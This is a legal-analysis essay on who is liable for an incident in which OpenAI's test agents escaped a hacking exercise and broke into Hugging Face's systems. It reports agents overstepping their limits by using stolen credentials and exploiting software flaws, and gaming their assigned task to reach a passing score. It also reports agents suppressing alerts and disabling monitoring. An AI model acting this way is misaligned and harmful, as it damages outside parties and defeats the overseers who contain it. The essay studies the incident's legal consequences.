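OpenAI's reply that other laboratories share the problem is partly an appeal to industry custom. Courts accept evidence of what others in a trade do, because a precaution that nobody takes may be impractical or too expensive, but custom does not decide the question. In a 1932 case, Learned Hand considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecast, and few tug owners supplied one. The court still held the owners responsible, because radios were cheap and useful and the whole trade might have been slow to adopt them.

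Accidents at other laboratories can count for or against a developer. An accident is weaker evidence of carelessness if careful companies also have them, but a developer should expect and prepare for accidents that are common. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, Anthropic and Google disclosed similar cases of unauthorised access after OpenAI announced its own. Those disclosures came too late to show what OpenAI knew in July.

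The parties would also have to agree on whose practices to compare OpenAI's with. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that OpenAI sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that could have "perfectly prevented" the intrusion. If a court compared OpenAI with security engineers who handle dangerous software, its shared credential and its reliance on one service would look like poor practice. If the court compared it with other AI laboratories, the result would depend largely on how they were running their own cyber tests in July, and they have published little about that. Khlaaf's "perfectly" overstates the evidence, since OpenAI's agents kept finding ways through its defences in October. But a plaintiff needs to show only that ordinary practices would probably have prevented this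 intrusion.

OpenAI's own practice is better evidence than either comparison. It monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, so it cannot easily claim that it didn't know about monitoring or couldn't afford it.

### Evidence that the defendant holds

Weil thinks proving fault is the central difficulty in cases like this one. A plaintiff has to establish what counts as reasonable care in training, testing and containing an advanced model, although even developers cannot verify that a model will behave as intended. The plaintiff then has to prove that the company fell short of that standard, even though the company holds the records.

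A plaintiff who sues can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, but a court may dismiss the case before that stage if the complaint doesn't include enough facts to make the claim plausible. In the July case, unusually, OpenAI identified itself and published a long report. The first group to sue took much of its account from that report and from the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. A developer that disclosed less would be harder to sue, which gives companies a reason to disclose as little as they can. Mandatory reporting and official investigations can partly correct this.

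A jury may sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm and that such accidents rarely happen unless someone has been careless. OpenAI controlled the test, but nobody has seen enough escapes to say how often they happen to careful developers.

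California does not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. Hugging Face therefore could not use the network layers that OpenAI added in August to prove negligence. The rule does not exclude evidence of the decision in June to let the test continue.

### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

California does not let a developer avoid these questions by arguing that its agents acted on their own. AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026 and reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

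Legislators were barring a defence that, as far as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew, had never succeeded. The office gave an example of a defendant who had tried it. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man travelling to his grandmother's funeral that he could claim a discount after the flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02.

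TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, two business groups, opposed the bill. They said they understood its purpose but feared that courts would exclude all evidence about an AI system's behavior, including evidence a defendant needed to dispute causation or foreseeability. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defenses remained. Under the final text, a defendant may still present any other affirmative defense, evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

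| What OpenAI might argue | Position under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agents chose to attack Hugging Face, so OpenAI is not liable | Barred |
| No reasonable developer would have expected agents to attack another company | Allowed, as an argument about foreseeability |
| The agents would have got out even if OpenAI had monitored them | Allowed, as an argument about causation |
| Flaws in Hugging Face's software contributed to the break-in | Allowed, as an argument about comparative fault |

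The barred argument, that the agents chose the attack, and the argument that the company could not have foreseen it can rest on the same facts, such as the new ways in which the agents cooperated. But foreseeability depends on what the company knew, so a plaintiff can answer the second argument with the company's own records. The barred argument would end the case without anyone looking at those records.

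Comparative fault reduces what a defendant pays but doesn't excuse the defendant. If Hugging Face had lost $10 million and a jury assigned it 20% of the fault because of flaws in its dataset processor, it would recover $8 million.

AB 316 prohibits a defense, but it does not by itself make a developer liable. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". A plaintiff still has to prove every element of some other claim, including what the defendant knew if the claim requires knowledge.

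### Why computer-crime law fits badly

If someone at OpenAI had personally broken into Hugging Face's servers, that person would have committed a crime. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. Weil points out that Congress wrote that language for humans. He adds that if an employee had done the hacking to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired, trained and instructed that person carefully. AI systems are neither employees nor legal persons, so under current law there is no wrongdoer for whose act OpenAI would be liable.

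A prosecutor would therefore have to find the guilty state of mind among OpenAI's staff. Calo doubts that this would succeed. He tells The Straits Times that a company would have to be at least reckless, meaning that it was "substantially certain the crime would occur" and went ahead anyway.

Calo's explanation requires more than the usual definition of recklessness, which is consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In the invented example, managers who knew of a 5% chance of a $100 million loss and went ahead to save $2 million might be reckless in the usual sense, but they would be far from substantially certain of the loss. Calo's conclusion is still probably right about the federal offence of intentional access, because knowingly risking that agents will break in is different from intending them to.

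Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says courts have not had to decide whether anything that isn't human, such as an AI agent, can form the required state of mind, and he does not think they are ready to. He sees more promise in civil cases, where the burden of proof is lower and judges and juries can apply existing standards of care in product design, but he calls the law there "a bit unwritten" as well. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

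### The two lawsuits over the July intrusion

The state of California and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, have sued OpenAI over Hugging Face in San Francisco Superior Court. Neither pleads negligence. LASST's suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm by its own rogue systems, according to a CNBC report that Constantin relays. Both plaintiffs name the two entities that make up OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation.

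| | LASST | California |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Claims | Unfair competition, based largely on the state's anti-hacking law | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Decisions attacked | Turning off classifiers, setting tasks the agents could not solve as intended, supervising them poorly | Testing models known to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missing warnings, misleading the public |
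| Main things to prove | That LASST lost something itself, and that OpenAI acted knowingly or unfairly | That OpenAI's practices were unlawful, unfair or deceptive, and that they unreasonably endanger the public |
| Remedy sought | A court order and legal fees, but no damages | A court order, civil penalties, surrender of profits and return of money or property |
| OpenAI's reply | The suit is "completely without merit" | The state is singling out OpenAI for a problem across the industry |

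In mid-November, IBTimes UK reported that no court had yet decided whether OpenAI broke California law.

### LASST's problem of proving knowledge

LASST sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, says in California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) that he decided "somebody" should sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and Nvidia agreed to buy the company. As far as LASST knows, no agent has ever hacked LASST itself.

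That creates a difficulty before the court can consider OpenAI's conduct. California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, gives the computer's owner a right to sue. LASST is instead using the Unfair Competition Law, which lets others challenge a business practice that breaks another law if they have lost money or property because of it. The group claims as its loss dozens of hours of staff time taken from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public, including three briefings it has already given, according to Bot Mutiny.

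California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sue under this law if a practice threatened its existing mission and it spent resources responding, not counting the lawsuit itself. LASST's claim seems designed to fit that ruling. OpenAI can reply that explaining the legal dangers of new technology is LASST's ordinary work, so the intrusion changed the subject of that work without adding to the group's expenses. It can also argue that AB 316 does not apply, because that law covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff" and the agents never touched LASST's computers.

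If LASST gets past this stage, it has to prove that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access. Lotz describes two versions of the allegation. In one, the agents themselves acted knowingly. In the other, OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

There is unusually good evidence of what the agents knew, because they wrote down their reasoning. LASST quotes passages in which agents recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". But to use this evidence against the company, a court would have to accept that a machine can know something in the legal sense and that its knowledge counts as the company's. Tokson's comments suggest that courts are unlikely to accept this for now.

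The law on what employees knew is clearer, but the evidence is weaker. OpenAI's staff knew before 11 July that agents had abused Artifactory, but no published evidence shows that anyone there knew before 20 July that agents were inside Hugging Face. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court said wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so failing to look is not enough. OpenAI left the test without a monitor, but its staff investigated the alerts and took Artifactory offline, which people trying to stay ignorant would be unlikely to do. On the public evidence, this looks much more like carelessness than wilful blindness, though internal messages could change that.

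LASST has a better chance with its separate claim that OpenAI's practices were unfair, because it does not depend on a hacker's state of mind. The group argues that OpenAI pushes the cost of its unsafe decisions onto others. It cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders called on organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority, as Lotz reports. A judge could find it unfair for a company to tell others to spend money defending themselves while it takes too little care with its own tests. However, California courts do not agree on how to judge unfairness. One common approach weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, and OpenAI would say that testing dangerous models is very useful.

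One part of the order LASST wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. If OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing in July, a repeat of the July intrusion might not violate this ban. Whitmer hopes for an order that leads OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. The order's parts aimed at unfair practices are more likely to achieve that, but a judge would have to specify which practices OpenAI must stop.

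### What California has to prove

California Attorney General Bonta does not need to show that the state lost anything, because public prosecutors can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without an injury of their own. His case also does not depend entirely on the law against hacking, since he challenges OpenAI's statements as well as its conduct. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive.

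To prove deception, the state has to show that particular statements by OpenAI were likely to mislead people, but not that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. According to CBS News, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its testing took place under strict controls and with constant oversight. If OpenAI said that about tests like ExploitGym, the claim is strong, because nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning and the test continued after an alert. The claim is much weaker if OpenAI was describing other tests, or only its aims.

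Public nuisance is a more ambitious claim. The harm has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, traditionally through something like a blocked road or a factory that fouls the air. California courts have extended it to products. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an order for former makers of lead paint to pay for removing hazards from older houses. According to IBTimes UK, California now argues that unsafe training and testing endanger businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs any social value of the unsafe tests.

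OpenAI can point out that the lead was still in the walls when the court ruled, whereas the July test is over and the company has rebuilt its research environment. So the state needs to show that the danger continues. The state's best evidence may be two more recent disclosures by OpenAI, both of which Bonta cites. In early October, the Associated Press reports, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found models harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI was probably more open than the law requires in publishing these findings, but they support Bonta's claim that the risk has not gone away.

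OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to the state. If it knew of a dozen before 7 July, they are strong evidence that it should have foreseen another. Those it discovered afterwards cannot show what it should have known in July, but they could help persuade a judge that an order is necessary.

The civil penalties may be small. At $2,500 per violation, 80 violations would cost each of the two defendants $200,000, or $400,000 in total. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person who was misled, as California courts have sometimes done in deception cases. The court order the state is seeking is likely to matter more to OpenAI. It would require the company to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A judge with much less technical knowledge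 than OpenAI's staff would then be deciding matters that the company has so far decided for itself.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards. These steps are a reasonable response to the demand for a court order, because a judge may see less need to compel what a company is already doing, but they do not address the allegations about what OpenAI did and said before July.

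### Florida, the FTC and other inquiries

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the intrusion. The suit is mainly about the safety of ChatGPT's users. It claims negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On 28 September, Uthmeier used the same case to ask for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, Bot Mutiny reports. This goes further than California's request because it would restrict the development of new models, not just their testing. Courts usually grant a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win and waiting for a trial would cause serious harm. Uthmeier may therefore have to connect a complaint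 about a consumer product to the dangers of internal research.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Hugging Face was not a consumer in the July test, so the FTC may find it easier to examine what the companies told their customers about safety than how they ran their experiments. The Pennsylvania Attorney General had already joined a coalition of states that demanded information from OpenAI about the intrusion. The California Attorney General's office issued an investigative subpoena in October, a month before it sued. Such demands can produce internal records that a private plaintiff could get only by filing a lawsuit that survives dismissal.

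## Liability without fault

A developer may owe compensation even when nobody can prove it was careless. American law already makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and manufacturers for defects in their products. It also makes people who use dynamite pay for nearly any damage the blasting does. None of these rules fits an internal AI test neatly.

### Vicarious liability and the bouncer

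Vicarious liability is a duty to pay for somebody else's wrong. An employer has this duty under respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". The victim must prove that the employee did wrong in the course of assigned work, but does not have to prove that the employer was careless.

The doctrine does not apply to the July agents, because an AI agent is not a legal person and so cannot commit the wrong the doctrine requires. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling AIs to follow the law to telling cows or rocks to do so.

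Lim and Morgan (*Tort Law and AI*, 2024) object that victims should not lose rights because a business has switched from its existing methods to new technology. Lior (*AI Entities as AI Agents*, 2020) had already applied respondeat superior to AI by analogy.

Weil considers what would follow if the law gave AI systems duties of their own, and compares them to a nightclub's bouncer. If the bouncer is too rough at the door and breaks a customer's arm, the club is liable because he was doing his job, though badly. If he leaves the door to attack a romantic rival, the club is not liable because the quarrel was personal. The July agents were trying to get the passing score OpenAI had set as their goal, though by forbidden means. Weil therefore treats them like the rough bouncer and thinks OpenAI would probably be liable. A model pursuing a goal it had acquired in training without its developer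 intending it would be more like the bouncer who attacks his rival.

This would make a developer liable for a model that cheats at its assigned task, but perhaps not for the hypothetical model that reserved $60,000 of a university's computer time for no reason. A developer would then gain by arguing in court that its model was more misaligned than the plaintiff claimed. OpenAI could make this argument about the July agents that ruined their own scores to help the others, since they were arguably no longer doing their assigned task.

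The exception makes sense for the bouncer because the club did not create his grudge and had little chance to remove it. A model's unwanted aim, by contrast, arises from the data and rewards its developer chose. Applying the exception here would excuse the developer for something it had more influence over than any employer has over an employee's private quarrels.

Courts could soften the result, because they have never agreed on exactly where a job ends. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* gives the example of a hired furniture mover who stops for packing tape, also buys a lottery ticket, and hits a car during the stop. Some courts ask whether the accident was a typical risk of the employer's business. In 1968 a federal appeals court in New York held the US government liable for a drunken Coast Guard seaman who, while returning to his ship, turned wheels that flooded a dry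 dock's tanks and partly sank it. He was not serving his employer, but the court thought the risk of such damage came with having a crew there. By the same reasoning, unintended aims are a typical risk of training models, and the developer would be liable for the harm they cause.

*Acting with AI* (2026) uses the term "autonomous drift" for harm that the user did not choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. It compares drift to an employee's detours and also applies strict product liability to it. Strict product liability could cover some cases that vicarious liability misses, provided that the model counts as a product.

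Legislators can avoid the question of the agent's aims. According to Weil, bills introduced in Rhode Island and New York start from the principle that somebody should be liable when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. If neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was careless about it, the developer would be liable, however careful it was. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026), it would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. The state bills would remove the jealous bouncer's exception without requiring anyone to treat an AI as a person.

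### Is a model in a test a product?

American product liability covers products that are defective when their makers sell them. In most states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For example, an AI shop assistant would have a defective design if it were sold with full control of the shop's payment system when it only needed to read past orders. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn customers about a risk. A developer might therefore be liable if it knew that its agents look for ways around a blocked connection and did not tell its customers.

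Under both rules, liability depends on what the maker could reasonably have done, which makes them closer to negligence than the label "strict" suggests. California law helps plaintiffs more. Since a 1978 ruling there, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That would help plaintiffs suing an AI developer, which holds most of the evidence. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead.

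The July test raises a more basic problem for product liability, because OpenAI never sold the prototype. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lists internal deployment among the limits on the scope of product liability. OpenAI did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but with safeguards that it removed for the test, so a plaintiff would be complaining about a version that no customer could buy. A failure-to-warn claim would also fit poorly, because Hugging Face was not using the agents and had no instructions to follow.

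The usual reason for product liability also applies to internal tests. Lawfare argues that the developer is generally best placed to reduce the risks, through its choices about training, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost through its prices. A developer has even more control over a system in its own laboratory than over a product in a customer's hands. But the doctrine developed around sales, so a court would have to extend it to cover internal tests.

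### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) establishes that software is a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026.

A claimant has to prove a defect, damage, and a link between the two, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, a court can consider the product's cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after sale, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). The manufacturer is liable for defects that an AI system acquires by learning while the manufacturer still controls it. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates,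 so a developer that runs a model on its own servers controls it for as long as the model is in use.

The directive also helps claimants obtain evidence and prove their case. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant disobeys, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The defendant may rebut either presumption. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany has gone further and will let its courts order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and software providers.

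Manufacturers keep one defence similar to an argument about foreseeability, which is that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A company's own ignorance is not enough if anyone else could have discovered the defect. Countries can drop this defence. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Finland's draft law leaves it out, while Sweden and Germany proposed to keep it, partly so that insurers can predict their costs.

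Member states had until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and most seemed likely to miss the deadline. At the beginning of November, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 states had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. The count misses Germany's act, published on 27 October, so at least three states had finished. The Irish government said it would be on time, but it had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament that day, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The delay matters to victims because they normally cannot rely on a directive to sue a private party until it is part of national law. Until then, courts can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive,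 as far as that law's wording allows.

Even prompt transposition would not have helped Hugging Face:

| What a claim under the directive needs | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| A product that reached the market or entered service from 9 December 2026 | The test took place five months earlier |
| A product on the market, or in service in the course of business | OpenAI never sold the prototype, and an internal test is a doubtful case of putting a product into service |
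| A human claimant | Hugging Face is a company |
| Injury, damage to property not used only for work, or loss of data not used for work | The agents copied data and took credentials, and Hugging Face had to rebuild business machines |

A similar company's claim would fail on the last two conditions in 2027 as well, even if the agents came from a product on sale. The directive covers the destruction of data but leaves leaks to privacy law. It also excludes purely financial loss. If an agent deleted a person's family photographs, that person could claim the cost of recovering them, but a business could not do the same for its customer records. Both could still rely on other national rules, including those on negligence.

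The manufacturer of a device that an agent broke into might also have to pay the owner of the photographs. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), a hacker's use of a weakness in a product does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If an agent got in through a defective home storage device, the owner could claim the full loss from the device's maker without finding out whose agent it was. Britain may adopt similar rules. Its Law Commission proposed in October to treat software and AI as products, but does not expect to report until late 2027.

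### Abnormally dangerous activities

The law imposes liability without fault for blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals, because these activities remain dangerous even when people do them carefully. The liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. Weil and Porcaro both want to extend this liability to advanced AI.

Many American courts decide whether an activity carries liability without fault by weighing together six factors from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. An activity need not satisfy all six.

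| Factor | A hacking test with safeguards lowered |
|---|---|
| A high risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | Present if the model is capable and the environment weak |
| Harm that is likely to be great | Modest in July, but potentially severe if agents got into a hospital or a power grid |
| A risk that reasonable care cannot remove | In dispute |
| An activity that is not in common use | Points towards strict liability, since few organisations run such tests |
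| An unsuitable place | Depends on whether the test machines have any connection to the outside |
| Dangers that outweigh the activity's value to the community | Points the other way, since the tests show which safeguards a model needs |

Under the newer Restatement (Third)'s shorter test, strict liability applies to an activity that is not in common use and that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The test no longer considers social value, which helps plaintiffs in AI cases, but its emphasis on physical harm hurts them. Porcaro accepts that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not stolen data. He thinks courts could extend it, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical harm, and that state legislatures could do so more easily.

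Whether strict liability applies would probably depend on the dispute over reasonable care. In 1990 Judge Richard Posner refused to apply it to a chemical leak from a railway tank car near Chicago, reasoning that negligence law was enough because care could have prevented the leak. OpenAI could make the same argument about the July intrusion only by conceding that a careful company would have contained its agents. If it argues that nobody could have known about the flaws in Artifactory, it strengthens the case for strict liability. Heidy Khlaaf's claim that basic engineering would have prevented the intrusion helps a plaintiff prove negligence but weakens the claim that the danger was unavoidable. A plaintiff can plead both negligence and strict liability, then rely on whichever the evidence supports.

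Weil cited the July incident as a case in which precautions that were "not obviously careless" had failed, but he wrote before OpenAI disclosed the earlier warnings, and the incident now looks like a weaker example than he thought. The best evidence that a danger can persist despite good care came in October, when OpenAI's agents found new ways through an environment the company had spent months strengthening.

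### How the rule changes a developer's choice

Strict liability spares the plaintiff from having to prove fault, and it also gives the developer a reason to take precautions that no court could identify. Suppose a developer is planning a hacking test, and an escape would cost outsiders $10 million. Without precautions, the chance of an escape is 10%. Isolating the machines costs $100,000 and cuts the chance to 4%. Thoroughly reviewing the model's past reasoning to find and remove the tasks most likely to make it cheat costs another $150,000 and cuts the chance further, to 1%.

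A court can tell whether the machines were isolated but not whether the review was thorough, because a hasty review produces much the same paperwork.

| Developer's choice | Cost of care | Expected harm to outsiders | Developer's expected cost under negligence | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither precaution | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
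| Isolation only | $100,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Isolation and thorough review | $250,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |

Under negligence, the developer isolates the machines but skips the review, because a court that sees the isolation will find the developer careful and award nothing. Under strict liability, the developer does both. This is also best for everyone together, since the total cost of care and harm is $350,000 with the review and $500,000 without it. The Hand formula requires the review, which costs $150,000 and would prevent $300,000 of expected harm, but a court cannot enforce that duty if it cannot see whether the developer did the review.

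Courts have more evidence in AI cases than in many others because logs and transcripts survive. But much of the care that matters in AI development is a matter of judgement, such as how hard to look for impossible tasks or how seriously to take an odd result.

### Would developers test less?

Strict liability raises the cost of the most careful version of the test from $250,000 to $350,000 and rules out the cheaper version that negligence law allows. A developer that valued the results at $200,000 would run the test with isolation alone under negligence but cancel it under strict liability. The public would then lose whatever it might have learned from the test.

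The objection is strongest if the law is strict about harm from tests but lenient about harm after release. If a developer also had to pay for harm its model did after release, skipping a test would expose it to larger claims later, so the test's results would be worth more to it. Legislators can also require tests, or fund those that mainly benefit others. Some tests should not be run, such as one whose results are worth $200,000 to everyone combined but whose precautions and harm together cost $350,000.

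### Insolvency and insurance

A company cannot pay more than it has, so liability beyond that amount gives it no further reason to take care. Suppose the developer in the example has only $4 million. Isolation alone would now cost it $100,000 plus 4% of $4 million, or $260,000. Adding the review would raise the total to $290,000, so the developer skips the review even under strict liability. The review would be worth paying for only if the developer had more than $5 million to lose. OpenAI could easily have paid for the damage from the July intrusion, but an attack on critical infrastructure might cost more than any developer is worth.

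Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that covered the whole $10 million would charge at least $400,000 for a test with isolation alone and at least $100,000 for one with both isolation and review, and the saving would more than pay for the review. This works only if the insurer can tell which precautions the company has taken. An insurer is more likely to manage this than a court, because it can inspect the precautions before the test and refuse cover, whereas a court sees only the evidence left afterwards. Weil would require cover from the time a company starts to use a model internally, and perhaps earlier. A requirement that began at release would not have applied to the July prototype.

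Some risks are too large for insurers to cover, or too likely to produce many claims at once. If thousands of companies use the same model, one flaw could cause losses in all of them on the same day. For these risks, Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. After a smaller accident, the developer would also pay for the larger disaster it had risked.

Suppose the careful test above also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $500 billion more than the developer and its insurers could pay. The expected uncovered loss is $500,000 per test. Ordinary escapes happen in 1% of tests, so to make the developer pay for that risk, a court would have to add $50 million to the award after each escape, five times the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional.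 This award would fall below that ratio, but estimates of one in a million are guesswork, and if the disaster were ten times as likely, the addition would be $500 million, or fifty times the compensation. Punitive damages also normally require conduct worse than carelessness, so imposing them on a careful developer would take a change in the law.

ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares several approaches to harm by autonomous AI and calls for more research on how to combine them. The need is clearest with disasters, because the prospect of paying damages cannot deter a company that the disaster would bankrupt. Preventing disasters therefore depends on rules that apply before a system is tested, such as minimum standards of isolation.

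### Small developers and silent ones

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025) responds to him in *The Case for AI Liability*. Frazier also thinks the norms around AI are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law. This is a stronger objection to negligence than to strict liability, because strict liability does not require a court to know what careful developers do.

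The worry that strict liability would hurt small developers is more serious, because a large company can absorb a $10 million loss and a small one may have to close. But the harm to the clinic or the university is the same whoever trained the model, and exempting small developers would make their victims subsidise them. Legislators could instead limit strict liability to models above a capability threshold, which would exempt most small companies. A small company with a very capable model would still need insurance, because unlike OpenAI it could not afford to carry the risk itself, and insurers with little experience of such models might charge it too much.

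Strict liability also gives developers a reason to stay silent. A careful developer that finds its agents in somebody else's servers would owe nothing under negligence, but under strict liability, admitting it would mean paying for the full loss. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in July without learning whose model was responsible, so a developer that said nothing might have escaped liability. Lopez points out that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. He describes a Linux Foundation project, launched in November, that would help to trace agents to whoever started them. Such a register would work for agents that identify themselves, but the July agents were using stolen credentials. For agents like those, the law would need penalties for failing to report that are large enough to make a developer prefer paying the victim to risking discovery.

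## Control shared among several companies

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took advantage of mistakes by several organisations besides OpenAI. They got out through flaws in JFrog's Artifactory. According to OpenAI, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Agents also launched attacks from a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put on the internet without requiring a login. Hugging Face's own systems ran code hidden in a dataset.

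A court would have to decide whether any of these mistakes excuses another party, and then divide the loss among those at fault.

### Intervening cause

An intervening cause is an event that follows a defendant's careless act and helps cause the harm. It excuses the defendant only if it was far outside the risk the defendant created. In a 1980 New York case, a contractor had barely fenced off a hole in a street. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a man working there. The court held the contractor liable because a proper barrier is meant to keep cars out, whatever makes a driver lose control.

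This doctrine would not help OpenAI much. The flaws in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's dataset processor existed before the test began, so they did not intervene between OpenAI's decisions and the harm. The agents' choice to attack came later, but AB 316 bars the defence that they acted autonomously. Containment is also meant to prevent this kind of event, in which agents reach outsiders.

Modal's customer could argue, though weakly, that OpenAI's unmonitored test came between its mistake and the damage, but misuse by strangers is the main danger of leaving such a program open. A better argument is that the damage might have happened without the customer's mistake, because the agents had other ways in and out. On 12 July, one agent used the customer's program to download a private file, and that evening another downloaded the same file through Artifactory. The customer was also a victim,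 because the agents took control of its program.

Modal bears little responsibility. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the agents had not compromised its platform (quoted in Willison, 2026). Modal's customer was running a version of CyberGym, a security test. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the original CyberGym software doesn't include the open access point, so its makers are not to blame for it either.

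JFrog's accountability depends on whether reasonable testing would have found the flaws, since careful companies also ship software with bugs. In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog blames nobody and praises OpenAI for reporting the flaws. But it mentions that agents can exploit "even an upload credential left behind", which seems to refer indirectly to the credential OpenAI shared among its runs. JFrog also says that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the "first security event". If it is counting from the discovery on 5 July, the patches protected the system only briefly, because agents were using another unknown flaw by 8 July.

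### Comparative fault

Under comparative fault, a jury gives each party a percentage of the blame. Suppose Hugging Face lost $10 million, and a jury assigned 65% to OpenAI, 20% to Hugging Face, 10% to Modal's customer and 5% to JFrog. Hugging Face would recover $8 million. California lets a victim collect its whole award for financial loss from any one of the defendants at fault, so Hugging Face could demand all $8 million from OpenAI. OpenAI could then claim $1 million from the customer and $500,000 from JFrog. If the customer had no money, the other defendants, not Hugging Face, would have to cover its share.

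Hugging Face's percentage would be the hardest to set. Its business includes processing files from strangers, so it should expect some to be hostile. The attack also ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. That suggests the earlier alerts were slower, but the rule that keeps OpenAI's later repairs out of evidence would probably exclude this change too.

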